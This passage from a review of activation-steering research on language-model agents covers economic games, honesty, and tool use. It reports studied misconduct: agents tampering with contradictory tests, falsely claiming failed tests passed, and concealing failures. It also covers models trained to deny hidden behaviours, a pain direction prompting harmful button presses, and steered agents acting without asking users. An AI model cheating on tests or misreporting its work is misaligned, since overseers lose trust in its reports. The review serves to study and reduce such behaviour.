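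Zhang and colleagues also checked whether their direction simply changed the numbers the model gave. It had almost no effect on three arithmetic puzzles. But the puzzles have definite answers, so a mild push towards larger numbers might not change the model's responses. The same push could look like generosity in most of the games, where the larger number is the more generous choice. Asking the model how much it wants to keep would test this more directly, since the generous answer would then be a smaller number.

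Selfishness may not be a single trait. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on a dictator game from Leng and Yuan (2024) that separates self-interest, competitiveness, dislike of unequal outcomes and concern for total welfare. Given a choice between $50 for each player and $45 for themselves with $10 for the other, a self-interested player would take the first option, while a competitive player would take the second to end up with more than the other player. Subtracting an altruism direction doesn't specify whether the model should become self-interested or competitive.

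Wang and colleagues also argue that the activations for one concept fall into several clusters, so different inputs need different directions. Their method chooses a direction for each input based on the model's current activation. On TruthfulQA, it improved a combined score for truthful and informative answers by 9.9% on average over the best single-direction method.

### One model and one judge

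Sun and Zhang tested one model at one size, and every game ended after one decision. In scenarios with a history, the model only read about earlier rounds, and there were no later rounds for its choice to affect.

GPT-4.1-mini selected the answers for building the directions, rated the responses and extracted the choices. Its ratings were not independent of the choices, because it read the response and the choice together. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, it rated defection as unaltruistic, so much of the rise in ratings reflected the rise in cooperation. Some of the agreement between ratings and choices therefore comes from the rating method, which makes the disagreement in the trust game more informative.

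Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues note in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) that slight changes to a prompt can also significantly affect a model's decisions, so they tested several neutral versions of each prompt. Repeated samples from one wording can't show how much of an effect depends on that wording.

Across steering methods, changes in language and behaviour can still tend to occur together. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trained low-rank adapters for models' attention weights and tested them on writing tasks, social scenarios and the dictator and ultimatum games. It found that stronger steering of text went with stronger steering of agents. This general trend allows for exceptions like the trust game.

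### Steering single features in the prisoner's dilemma

Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, read the probabilities of two words instead of using a judge model. The prompt described a choice between "project green", which meant cooperation, and "project blue", which meant defection. Each player earned $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned $7 and the other earned nothing. Chojnacki measured the fourth-round choice after each of the 64 possible histories of the first three rounds.

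He used features from existing sparse autoencoders instead of building a direction from contrasting texts. For the small model Gemma-2B, he tried all 2,339 features that responded to some word in the prompt. The table gives the average probability of defection when he added a feature and when he subtracted it. Without steering, the probability was about 55% in the two Gemma models and 70% in Llama 3 8B.

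| Feature | Model | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sacrifice" | Gemma-2B | 22% | 69% |
| "Green" | Gemma-2B | 23% | 95% |
| "Blue" | Gemma-2B | 80% | 4% |
| "Environment" | Gemma-2-2B | 34% | 84% |
| "Environment" | Llama 3 8B | 42% | 95% |

The "sacrifice" feature also responds to text about hope, victims and opposition to violence, so its name describes only part of what activates it. A search through thousands of features will also find some that have large effects and suitable names by chance. The features for the colour words had even larger effects, as expected when the action is itself a colour word. Adding the "environment" feature may likewise have made the word "green" more likely without making the model more cooperative. Swapping the labels, so that green meant defection, would show whether the feature promotes cooperation or just the word "green".

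Features that sound relevant can also have little effect. Steering a "trust" feature gave a defection rate of 47% in one direction and 50% in the other. Chojnacki considered a "good faith/bad faith" feature in Llama 3 8B the most promising for alignment because it responded to a single concept and changed defection by 28 percentage points. His main text reports 47% defection when he added the feature and 75% when he subtracted it, but his appendix reports the reverse, so it is unclear which direction increases cooperation.

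### Lotteries and ultimatum offers

*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, September 2026) tested a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on choices between fixed options. In its lottery, the model chose between 50 tokens for certain and a 50% chance of a prize, which was raised from 10 to 180 tokens. The researchers recorded the switching point, the prize at which half of 40 simulated agents took the gamble. An agent indifferent to risk would switch at 100 tokens, where the gamble is also worth 50 on average.

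Unsteered agents switched at about 125 tokens. Boosting two features related to risk lowered the switching point to between 65 and 75, depending on the strength of the boost. The effect of prompts was harder to control. Agents with a "barely" risk-taking persona behaved as before, while "slightly" risk-taking ones gambled for prizes of 20 to 25, at most half the amount they could have taken for certain. In separate runs with a different set-up and answer format, unsteered agents switched at close to 100, so changes unrelated to risk moved the switching point by about 25 tokens.

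Fan and colleagues got the finest control from a probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations before safe and risky choices. By adjusting the dose, they could place the switching point anywhere from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2. But the model mostly gambled when the prize was large, so the classifier could have learned to detect large prizes. Adding its direction would then make the model treat a small prize as large, without changing its attitude to risk. The same doubt applies to the directions built from a model's own card choices, which barely affected a second game.

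The label is also a problem in the ultimatum game. Fan and colleagues had the model respond to offers out of 100 tokens and counted acceptance as altruism. The unsteered agents began accepting at about 30, and the probe could move this threshold between 30 and 60. However, a player who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero. When Zhang and colleagues steered their model towards generosity, its minimum acceptable offer rose, which they counted as concern for fairness. The two studies therefore treat opposite responses to a low offer as signs of good character.

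### Scoring the choice by a fixed rule

Experimenters should score the model's choice by a fixed rule, separately from its explanation. Before steering, they need to decide which number or move counts and what makes one choice more generous than another. The model can then put its decision alone on the final line, where a short script can read it without a judge. Experimenters should count responses with no valid decision separately, so that broken answers aren't scored as generous or selfish.

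If the model writes each possible amount as a single token, the experimenter can read the probabilities instead. Zhang and colleagues took the ten most likely tokens, discarded those that were not valid amounts and averaged the rest. This method gives an average even when most of the probability is on invalid answers, so the experimenter should also report the share on valid amounts.

A judge model can still rate the explanation, preferably with the amount removed. In the trust-game example, the script would record a fall from $60 to $30 regardless of what the model wrote about second chances.

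## Steering honesty and rule-breaking outside the setting where the direction was built

A fixed rule can score how much money a model gives away, but honesty is harder to score because the choice is itself a statement. In 2023, Zou and colleagues steered models towards truthfulness and scored them on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A fixed direction raised LLaMA-2-Chat-7B's accuracy by only about three points. Recomputing the steering vector for every question raised it by about 17 points, to 47.9%, but required extra runs of the model.

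These scores measure whether a model prefers a true statement to a popular false one when it gains nothing by lying. A model could score well and still hide its own mistake when admitting it would have bad consequences. A wrong answer is not necessarily dishonest either, since the model may have learned the misconception as fact. Experiments in 2026 tested conduct more directly by giving models failures to hide, games they could win by lying, or tests they could pass only by cheating.

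### An honesty direction built from reports of failure

In April 2026, researchers published a method for building an honesty direction from 50 scenarios in which the model must report its own failure. They applied it to Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B by comparing each model's activations under honest and dishonest system prompts. The dishonest prompt instructed the model to admit as little as possible. In the longer test conversations, the model played an agent that had, for example, published a live access key or disabled failing tests. A simulated user asked about one hidden part of the failure per turn.

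A judge model scored single replies from 0 for confident deception to 100 for full disclosure. Llama scored 93 with the honest prompt and 24 with the dishonest one. With the dishonest prompt, adding the direction to every prompt and reply token raised the score to 75, while adding it only to the reply tokens raised it to 38. The researchers suggest that steering weakens the malicious instruction before the reply begins, which fits Xu and Sun's finding that instructions work mostly through their own tokens. If so, the direction might act partly by making the model ignore such instructions, so it needs testing on prompts without instructions to conceal anything.

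### Steering only the tokens below a threshold

The researchers compared uniform addition with two methods that change only some tokens. They trained a logistic regression to separate honest from dishonest activations, then used its weights as the direction v and its decision boundary as a threshold m. In Zou and colleagues' utility test, a direction from logistic regression had classified well but hardly steered the model. In this study, the logistic regression direction was close to the difference of means, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 for honesty in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen.

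If v has length 1, then p = h · v gives a token's position along the direction. The three methods are:

uniform: h' = h + α × v

target: h' = h + (s − p) × v, only if p < m

mirror: h' = h + 2α × (m − p) × v, only if p < m

The target s is the average position of honest activations plus α times their standard deviation. The target method moves every token below the threshold to s. The mirror method moves each token in proportion to its distance below the threshold. At α = 1, the token ends up as far above the threshold as it started below it.

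Suppose the threshold is 1, and honest activations average 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With doses of 3 for uniform addition, 2 for the target method and 1 for the mirror method, s is 4 and three tokens move as follows:

| Token | Start | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a lie | −1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| From an ordinary sentence | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| From an honest admission | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

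Uniform addition moves the honest token, which needed no correction. The target method leaves that token alone but moves the ordinary token by 3.5, because the ordinary token lies just below the threshold. The mirror method moves the ordinary token by 1. In the experiments, the dose chosen for the target method was 36, so the method moved any token below the threshold to 36 standard deviations past the honest average.

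### What the three methods cost

In Llama, the activations for ordinary questions lie around or below the honesty threshold, and the target method paid for this. The researchers measured the cost on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They also tested a direction for compassion, built in the same way:

| Method | MMLU score, honesty direction | MMLU score, compassion direction |
|---|---|---|
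| No steering | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Uniform | about 69% | about 75% |
| Target | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 78.9% | 82.1% |

The target method's 16-point loss did not recur in Qwen, where honesty steering with this method lowered the score by only about 0.6 points. A threshold therefore preserves ability only if ordinary text falls on the right side of it, which experimenters can check before steering.

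MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers in 80 two-turn conversations, gave a similar ranking of the methods in Llama. The mirror method stayed close to the unsteered score, the target method scored lower with the honesty direction, and uniform addition fell below the unsteered score with both directions. In AlpacaEval, a judge chooses between the steered and unsteered models' answers, so a win rate of 50% means no loss. The clearest differences there came with a third direction, against toxicity. Over all the doses tried, the win rate was 44% to 51% for the target method and 49% to 53% for the mirror method. With uniform addition, it fell to 37% at a dose of 1 and 6% at a dose of 3. The larger dose was the one that restored polite behaviour under an abusive system prompt, but it also removed most of the model's usefulness.

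Steering also made the models repeat themselves as a conversation went on, which a test of single replies would mostly have missed. In the five-turn honesty conversations, uniform addition produced the most repetition and the mirror method the least. In ten-turn conversations with an emotionally overwhelmed user, the share of repeated four-token sequences within Llama's replies rose from about 4% to 18% under uniform addition. It rose less with the target method and stayed stable with the mirror method.

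### Honest statements and changed actions

The researchers then took the honesty direction to four new settings. MASK is a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. Among Us is a game in which two impostors try to defeat the rest of the crew without being identified, and the researchers steered only the impostors. They also fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, a narrow kind of training that makes a model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. These are the results for Llama:

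| Measure | No steering | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us games won by the crew | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Honest answers on MASK, fine-tuned model | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned answers, fine-tuned model | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |

MASK measures statements, but it tests honesty better than TruthfulQA because it compares what the model says under pressure with what it otherwise says it believes. Uniform addition did about as well on MASK, scoring 77.1%. In Qwen, all three methods raised the score from 63.2% to between 76% and 79%. Llama's gains were largest for known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for questions about statistics.

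Among Us comes closest to testing conduct, since lying is part of how an impostor plays. But the win rate doesn't show which part of the impostor's play changed. An impostor that admits its role will lose even if it still attacks the crew exactly as before. The researchers attribute the crew's wins to honesty because, they say, neither threshold method measurably reduced ability. Their MMLU result contradicts this for the target method in Llama, and a less capable impostor would also lose more games. The mirror method's 80% is therefore the safer estimate. Qwen also lost more games as an impostor when steered towards honesty.

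The fourth setting was AuditBench, a set of models trained to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it. An investigator agent tries to discover the behaviour, and the researchers let it question a steered copy of the model. The agent found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the honesty-steering tool from the original benchmark. This is useful for auditing, but a model that admits a behaviour may still carry it out.

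Steering made the fine-tuned model more honest on MASK than Llama had been before the fine-tuning (56.3%), but a fifth to a quarter of its answers were still misaligned, while the original model had given no misaligned answers. Steering therefore seems to have left most of the misalignment from the fine-tuning in place. The direction came from the original model and still worked after the fine-tuning.

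### Task badness and tampering with tests

Conduct is easier to measure clearly in coding agents, because an agent either edits a forbidden file or doesn't. In April 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that directions for emotion concepts can steer a model, and that steering with a desperation direction makes it cheat more often. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) used the same extraction method in *Breaking Bad* to look for a broader state they call task badness.

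Models wrote 1,774 short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering corrupted data, in which the work goes either well or badly. The instructions forbade emotional words and any direct statement of how the task was going. No story involved cheating. The direction is the difference between the mean activations on the two kinds of story, with components common in neutral dialogue removed.

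The main test used ImpossibleBench, in which the agent gets a coding task with contradictory tests and is told not to change them. The right response is to report that the task can't be done. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered Qwen3.6-27B at layer 51 and measured doses as fractions of the activation's length. On one task, the unsteered agent tampered with the tests in 97% of runs. Subtracting the task badness direction lowered this to 83% at a dose of −0.125, 39% at −0.25, 10% at −0.375 and zero at −0.5. On another task, where the unsteered agent cheated in 41% of runs, adding the direction raised cheating to 75% at +0.125 and 87% at +0.25.

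They also compared directions on the first task, all at a dose of −0.25:

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None, or a random vector | about 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Task impossibility | 80% |
| Hard task, but making progress | 77% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Emotional part of task badness | 33% |

The emotional part is the component of task badness that lies within the space spanned by 53 emotion directions. It mixes feelings such as desperation, shame and frustration. Steering with the remaining part at the same strength lowered cheating only to 70%.

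At −0.25, the agent still pointed out the contradiction between the tests but kept trying honest repairs until it ran out of submissions. The absence of cheating at −0.5 is much less reassuring, because in 13 of 20 runs the agent repeatedly reported that a test had passed just after receiving output showing that it had failed. It had stopped cheating because it no longer registered its failures. A score that counted only tampering would have ranked this dose best despite the false reports.

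The effect carried over to other models, with exceptions. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B programming problems and a forbidden function that returned the answer. The model used the function in 18.7% of runs without steering and 4.0% at a dose of −0.10, but adding the direction didn't increase cheating. Gemma-4-31B tampered with tests in 42% of runs without steering, 56% at +0.06 and 20% at −0.12. On a business task where the agent could copy a competitor's work, neither task badness nor desperation changed Gemma's behaviour. The instructions didn't say clearly whether opening the competitor's file was forbidden. The researchers infer that the direction affects only cheating that the model recognises as cheating, but one ambiguous task is weak evidence for that.

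### A direction built from the cheating itself

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, started from the misconduct instead of from stories. They took transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on impossible coding problems and had a judge mark the sentences in which it moved towards cheating and those in which it declined to cheat. Their direction runs from declining to cheating. They compared uniform steering with a cap, which trims a token's activation only when it goes too far towards cheating:

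h' = h − max(0, p − τ) × v

If the cap τ is 2, a token at 5 moves back to 2 and a token at 1 stays at 1. The cap was applied at layer 35 to every token of the model's reasoning.

The unsteered agent cheated on 27% of the impossible problems and solved 75% of the original, solvable ones. Capping cut cheating to 3% or less without significantly changing the solve rate. Uniform addition gave the best result. Meek and colleagues used gradient descent to train a vector to make honest sentences more likely and cheating ones less likely. When they added it at every reasoning token, cheating fell to 0% and the agent solved 82% of the original problems. So capping doesn't always preserve performance better than uniform addition, and how researchers obtain the vector may matter as much as how they apply it.

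Adding a list of principles against cheating to the prompt worked almost as well, with 2%. Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to become less effective in long sessions, where software may shorten the agent's context or other agents may contradict the instructions. That concern is reasonable, but on these problems the prompt left little for steering to improve.

The directions also reduced cheating on 309 tasks in ordinary language, after Meek and colleagues used 91 others to choose new thresholds. They then had the model write short stories in which someone asks the main character a question, and the character has something to lose by answering honestly. Steering towards cheating made characters lie more, and steering away from it made them lie somewhat less. The direction evidently represents something broader than tampering with code. However, a model can write a dishonest character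 without being dishonest itself, so these results are weak evidence about the model's own honesty.

### Emotion and authorization in a small model

An unreviewed 2026 experiment by one person tested emotion directions on Gemma-2-2B, a far smaller model. The model has failed a coding task seven times and will be shut down if its eighth attempt fails. It can solve the problem honestly or take a forbidden shortcut, such as setting a variable that marks the solution as verified. The experimenter added a direction for calm and confidence, at doses measured against the typical length of an activation:

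| Shortcut | No steering | Dose of −0.15 | Dose of +0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the "verified" variable | 26% | 4% | 44% |
| Copying a stored answer | 46% | 0% | 8% |

In the first scenario, steering toward calm and confidence made the model cheat more. The opposite happened in Qwen, where subtracting the emotional part of task badness, which points away from calm, reduced cheating. In the second scenario, steering either way reduced cheating, as it might if steering simply disrupted the model. This direction therefore can't be used as a general control on cheating. Calm and confidence also may not have been distinct, since their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.88.

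A direction for authorization had more consistent effects. The experimenter built it from 100 pairs of stories about an agent acting with or without permission, and removed its overlap with calm. Raising the dose from −0.10 to +0.10 clearly increased cheating in seven of nine combinations of shortcut and stated permission. The largest increase was for a false report to a verification server, from 20% to 72%, compared with 65% without steering. Steering had no effect when the shortcut was to insert a passing result into a database. If adding the direction makes the model assume that it has permission, some of the extra cheating may reflect a mistaken belief about the rules rather than a greater readiness to break them.

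The direction's effect depended on the story pairs used to build it, and cosine similarity to the original direction did not predict that effect. A version built from 50 story pairs matched for emotional tone had almost no effect, although its similarity to the original was 0.67. Another version, built from 100 new pairs, had a large effect with a similarity of only 0.60.

The absolute rates are unreliable. With the same judge model, the measured rate of unsteered cheating with the "verified" variable was 26% in one part of the work and 80% in another. Two judge models agreed only moderately on which responses were cheating (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The counts also included code that the model wrote, or claims that it had used the shortcut, but no file or server actually changed. The experimenter considers only gaps of more than about 15 percentage points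 robust to the choice of judge.

### Why suppressing a predictive direction can fail

The same experimenter trained classifiers to recognise cheating from the model's activations during its responses, then subtracted the classifiers' directions while the model wrote new responses. This hardly changed the model's cheating. With the direction meant to capture commitment to the shortcut, the average change in cheating over three conditions was zero according to one judge. According to the other, cheating fell by an average of 9 points, almost entirely because of a single condition.

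The experiment suggests two possible reasons why the directions predicted cheating but subtracting them failed to control it. The signal along the commitment direction peaked about halfway through the responses that cheated, roughly where the shortcut appears in the code, so it may track the writing of the shortcut rather than what led the model to choose it. In that case, a classifier could use the signal to detect cheating, but subtracting it would leave the cause of the choice intact. The experimenter also subtracted the directions at a later layer than the one used for successful emotion steering, which may have been too late.

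A classifier can also learn to recognise the situation instead of the act. Separate classifiers, trained on activations at the end of the prompt, predicted cheating with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 in conditions included in their training, but only 0.49 to 0.52 in conditions left out of it, where 0.5 is chance. They had apparently learned which scenarios and doses go with frequent cheating, and there is no reason to expect that removing that information would make the model behave better.

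Meek and colleagues did reduce cheating by suppressing a direction derived from it. Their choice of contrast may have helped. Cheating and declining to cheat both tend to come just before the agent acts, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35. Subtracting one from the other removes much of what they share, such as being about to finish, and leaves more of what distinguishes them. It may also have helped that they intervened while the model was still reasoning about what to do. But their model was more than ten times larger and their tasks were different, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

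A state can also make cheating more likely even if its level doesn't predict which runs will cheat. In GPT-OSS, task badness was as high in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, yet subtracting it reduced cheating. In Qwen, 73% of the runs that never cheated reached, at some point, the level of task badness at which other runs cheated.

A direction that has a strong effect when steered may do little at its natural strength. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports that adding a pain direction led a model, in 75% of trials, to press a button that only caused harm. The same direction was active without steering in 140 saved conversations where a user insulted, dismissed or gaslighted the model, but the model chose the button in none of 560 first choices there. Likewise, the steering strengths that worked for task badness were about ten times the natural rise that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues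 measured before Qwen tampered with a test.

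## Setting the dose in tool-using agents and measuring what capability is lost

The dose that completely stopped Qwen from tampering with tests also led it to report passes for tests it had failed. A milder dose reduced cheating without causing these false reports. Choosing a dose still requires ad hoc tuning, according to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026).

### How to run a dose sweep

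A dose sweep repeats the same tasks at a range of doses and scores every run in several ways:

1. Fix the unit of dose. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), for example, a dose of 1 moves an activation by the whole average gap between the two groups of activations that define the direction.
2. Run the agent without steering and at several doses of each sign, such as ±0.5, ±1, ±2 and ±4. Continue until the output breaks down at both ends.
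3. At every dose, repeat the runs with several random directions of the same length, at the same layer and tokens.
4. Score each run for the target behaviour, task success, coherent text and valid actions, meaning correctly formatted calls to tools that exist.
5. Choose the working dose on practice tasks and measure its effect on new ones.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested whether agents call a web tool when a request is harmful, and subtracted the effect of a matched random direction from that of the direction they were studying. If the studied direction cuts such calls from 70% to 40% and the random one cuts them to 60%, the studied direction accounts for 20 percentage points of the drop. If both cut the calls to zero, the comparison is inconclusive because the studied direction has no room to show a larger effect.

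Experimenters should also check how many runs received any steering. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, steering started with the first tool result, so the 23 of 100 GPT-OSS runs that never got one were not steered. Reply length is also worth recording, because unsteered honest replies can be much longer than steered ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tracks it across doses for this reason.

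In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) steered models both toward and away from tool calls. To find the steering direction, they ranked questions by how likely the model was to start its answer with a tool call, then subtracted the average activation for the least likely questions from the average for the most likely ones. In Qwen3-4B, increasing the dose from −2 to 3 raised the share of answers with a tool call from near zero to 79–100%, depending on the tool. At a dose of 3, some calls were malformed. In two other models, high doses produced calls to nonexistent tools, so the number of attempted calls kept rising after the agent had stopped using its tools properly.

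More tool use helped Qwen3-4B on questions about obscure subjects, where its accuracy rose from 29% without searching to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question. But *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering five models towards more tool use mostly lowered their accuracy or the quality of their results. A sweep therefore needs to measure task success directly, because more tool use can help on one task and hurt on another.

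### Five directions in a 35-billion-parameter agent

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (March 2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, targeting five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The model has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

Yap built the directions with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a weighted sum of a few feature vectors. The largest ones here had 16,384 features, of which at most 64 to 96 could be active for one token. Yap gave the model pairs of prompts designed to bring out or suppress a trait, then trained a linear regression to tell the two kinds apart from their active features. The steering direction is the sum of all the feature vectors, each multiplied by its regression weight:

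v = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Here w₁ is the regression weight of the first feature and d₁ is its vector. Adding v directly to the model's activations avoids the limit on how many features can be active at once. Yap did not compare these directions with plain difference-of-means directions, so it is unclear whether the autoencoders improved the steering.

The agent worked through 50 scenarios in coding, research, communication and data analysis. It could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question, and it had up to five turns. The tools returned prepared responses. Yap ran every scenario once without steering and once under each of 35 combinations of direction, dose and steered tokens, for a total of 1,800 runs.

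Without steering, the agent mostly asked for help. Questions to the user made up 78% of its tool calls, and in 38% of scenarios it called no tool at all. Adding the autonomy direction at every token changed this:

| Dose | Questions to the user per scenario | Other tool calls per scenario | Scenarios with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
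| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

At a dose of 2, the agent almost stopped asking and made seven times as many other calls. That increase was 1.01 standard deviations (95% interval 0.60 to 1.43), so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. Nearly half of its tool calls ran code, which it never did without steering.

Any one row of this table would be misleading on its own. Only the doses between 1 and 5 show that the direction can make the agent act independently. Testing only a dose of 1 might suggest that the direction makes the agent ask more questions, although that increase was within chance. Testing only a dose of 5 would suggest that it simply breaks the model.

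### Three shapes of dose curve

Yap sorts the five traits into three groups by how behaviour changed with dose. Autonomy and deference rose to a peak and then collapsed as the dose increased. The safe range can be narrow. When the deference direction was applied at every token, the agent averaged 1.22 tool calls per scenario, not counting questions, at a dose of 2 and none at a dose of 3.

Whether tool-use eagerness changed abruptly or gradually with dose depends on the measure. The share of scenarios with no tool call rose from 38% without steering to 52% at a dose of 1 and 58% at 2, then fell sharply to 26% at 3, where the agent searched the web compulsively and searches made up 88% of its calls. The average number of calls other than questions rose steadily over the same doses, from 0.30 to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00. Testing doses between 2 and 3 would help to settle whether the change is abrupt.

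Steering persistence and risk calibration only suppressed behaviour. The agent asked fewer questions but didn't take enough other actions in their place to count as a change of approach.

The deference direction is 2.7 times as long as the autonomy direction, which may partly explain why steering with it caused collapse at a lower dose. Length isn't the only factor, though. At a dose of 3, the tool-use direction was a bigger push than the deference direction relative to the typical size of the activations, yet the agent still called tools in 74% of scenarios under the tool-use direction and in none under the deference direction.

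### One shared effect on asking and acting

All five directions made the agent less likely to ask the user anything. Yap calls this shared effect an agency axis, running from handing decisions back to the user to acting alone. The table gives the effects at a dose of 2, in standard deviations:

| Direction added | Asked the user nothing | Other tool calls | Number of turns | Share of calls that ran code or wrote files |
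|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

No direction had its largest effect on its own trait. The persistence direction made the agent give up after fewer turns. Adding the deference direction made the agent defer less by Yap's measure, perhaps because the prompts defined deference partly as following instructions literally, which an agent can do without asking anything.

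The directions were almost perpendicular, with a highest cosine similarity of 0.086. Yap concludes that steering the model along different directions can produce the same behaviour. But most of these directions come from different layers, so their low cosine similarity is weak evidence for this.

General disruption could explain part of this pattern. The agent usually asked the user, so any steering strong enough to disrupt its habits would reduce asking. Yap does not report tests with random directions, which would show the size of this effect, or with negative doses, which would show whether the agent can be made to ask more. Disruption alone is unlikely to explain why the autonomy direction made the agent start running code, but it could explain most of the effects of the persistence and risk directions.

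If steering an agent towards morality or away from power-seeking makes it ask permission less often, the agent will also take more actions that nobody approved. Experimenters should therefore count the agent's questions to the user as well as measuring the target behaviour.

### Predicting risk without changing it

Only the tool-use direction gave the agent a new way of behaving, although the risk-calibration direction came from the same autoencoder at the same layer. Their regressions also explained similar shares of the difference between the prompts they had to distinguish, 79.5% for risk calibration and 79.2% for tool use. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in activation space, with a cosine similarity of −0.065.

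Yap describes the risk direction as causally inert, meaning that it accompanies bold or cautious behaviour without producing it. This goes further than the evidence, because the direction did stop the agent from asking questions. It may also affect kinds of risk that the scenarios didn't include. It is safer to conclude that the direction, like the classifiers for cheating, predicted behaviour well but wasn't useful for steering.

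### Steering after the model has read the prompt

Yap also tried adding the autonomy direction only to the tokens the agent generated. At a dose of 2, the agent asked 0.74 questions and made 0.32 other calls per scenario, compared with 1.04 and 0.30 without steering. Neither difference was clear. Adding the same direction only while the model read the prompt gave 0.24 questions and 1.16 other calls. Yap infers that whether the model asks or acts is determined while it reads the prompt.

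The timing of the steering may be part of the explanation. The model computes the probabilities for the first token of a reply at the last token of the prompt, so steering that starts with the reply comes too late to affect that first token. If the first few words determine whether the agent asks or acts, later steering can change little. Steering may still affect decisions the model makes later, since Meek and colleagues reduced cheating by steering only while the model reasoned. A test of fifty scenarios also can't rule out a modest effect.

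### When a broken agent looks safe

At a dose of 5, Yap's agent did nothing in any scenario. The measure of autonomy was whether the agent avoided asking the user questions, so this agent would score perfectly. It would also score perfectly on a test that counted harmful actions, because it wrote no files and ran no code.

Partial collapse is harder to spot. Suppose an experimenter steers an agent away from rule-breaking and runs it on 50 tasks at each dose:

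| Dose | Runs with a valid action | Tasks completed | Runs that break a rule | Rule-breaking among runs with a valid action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| 1 | 50 | 31 | 10 | 20% |
| 2 | 25 | 12 | 5 | 20% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The number of broken rules halves at each of the first two steps. The first drop is an improvement, because the agent still acts in every run and completes as many tasks. The second drop comes entirely from runs in which the agent does nothing. An experimenter who looked only at rule-breaking would choose a dose of 4.

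Yap uses the share of scenarios with no tool call as a sign of incoherence. This measure detects a complete collapse but is otherwise rough. The unsteered agent called no tool in 38% of scenarios, and some of those replies may have been sensible answers. An agent that makes four pointless web searches would also count as coherent. Yap doesn't report whether the agent completed its tasks, so the experiment can't show whether more autonomy made the agent more useful.

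### Dose and writing quality across 50 behaviours

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (November 2025), Bas and Novak measured how much steering degrades written answers. They built difference-of-means directions for 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles, famous people and misaligned behaviours such as deception. They added these directions to Llama 3.1 8B at doses from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100.

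Expression of the trait rose at low doses, peaked and then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell from the start and approached zero at the highest doses. Answers have already lost quality at the dose where the trait peaks, so that dose isn't the best one to use.

Steered answers averaged 49 for coherence, compared with about 88 when a prompt asked for the behaviour. For relevance they averaged 44, compared with 79 and 82 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all the trials, so they probably include doses well past the useful range and overstate the loss from a carefully chosen dose.

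Power-seeking was among the behaviours for which steering improved most on prompting. For misaligned behaviours as a group, the improvement was small, with steering scoring 71.3 and prompting the same model scoring 69.4. A high trait score is also weak evidence of how a model would act, because the judge may reward exaggeration. A model that rants about domination could score highly for power-seeking even if it couldn't carry out a plan to gain power.

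Bas and Novak found no shortcut for choosing the dose. How well a direction worked was unrelated to how much the two groups of source texts differed (a correlation of −0.045). In the case they plot, a vegan persona, directions built from more examples could be applied at higher doses before quality collapsed.

### Side effects on other behaviours

A steered model can stay fluent and still change in ways that nobody intended. In September 2025, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured such changes across 17 datasets. They steered three small models to answer harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias, using five methods, and then tested everything else. Their summary measure is

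Entanglement = √[(1/n) × Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²]

The sum runs over the n datasets outside the target. If steering raises one score by 6 points, lowers another by 8 and leaves a third unchanged, the average change is −0.7, but entanglement is √(100/3) = 5.8. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, though it also counts improvements as side effects.

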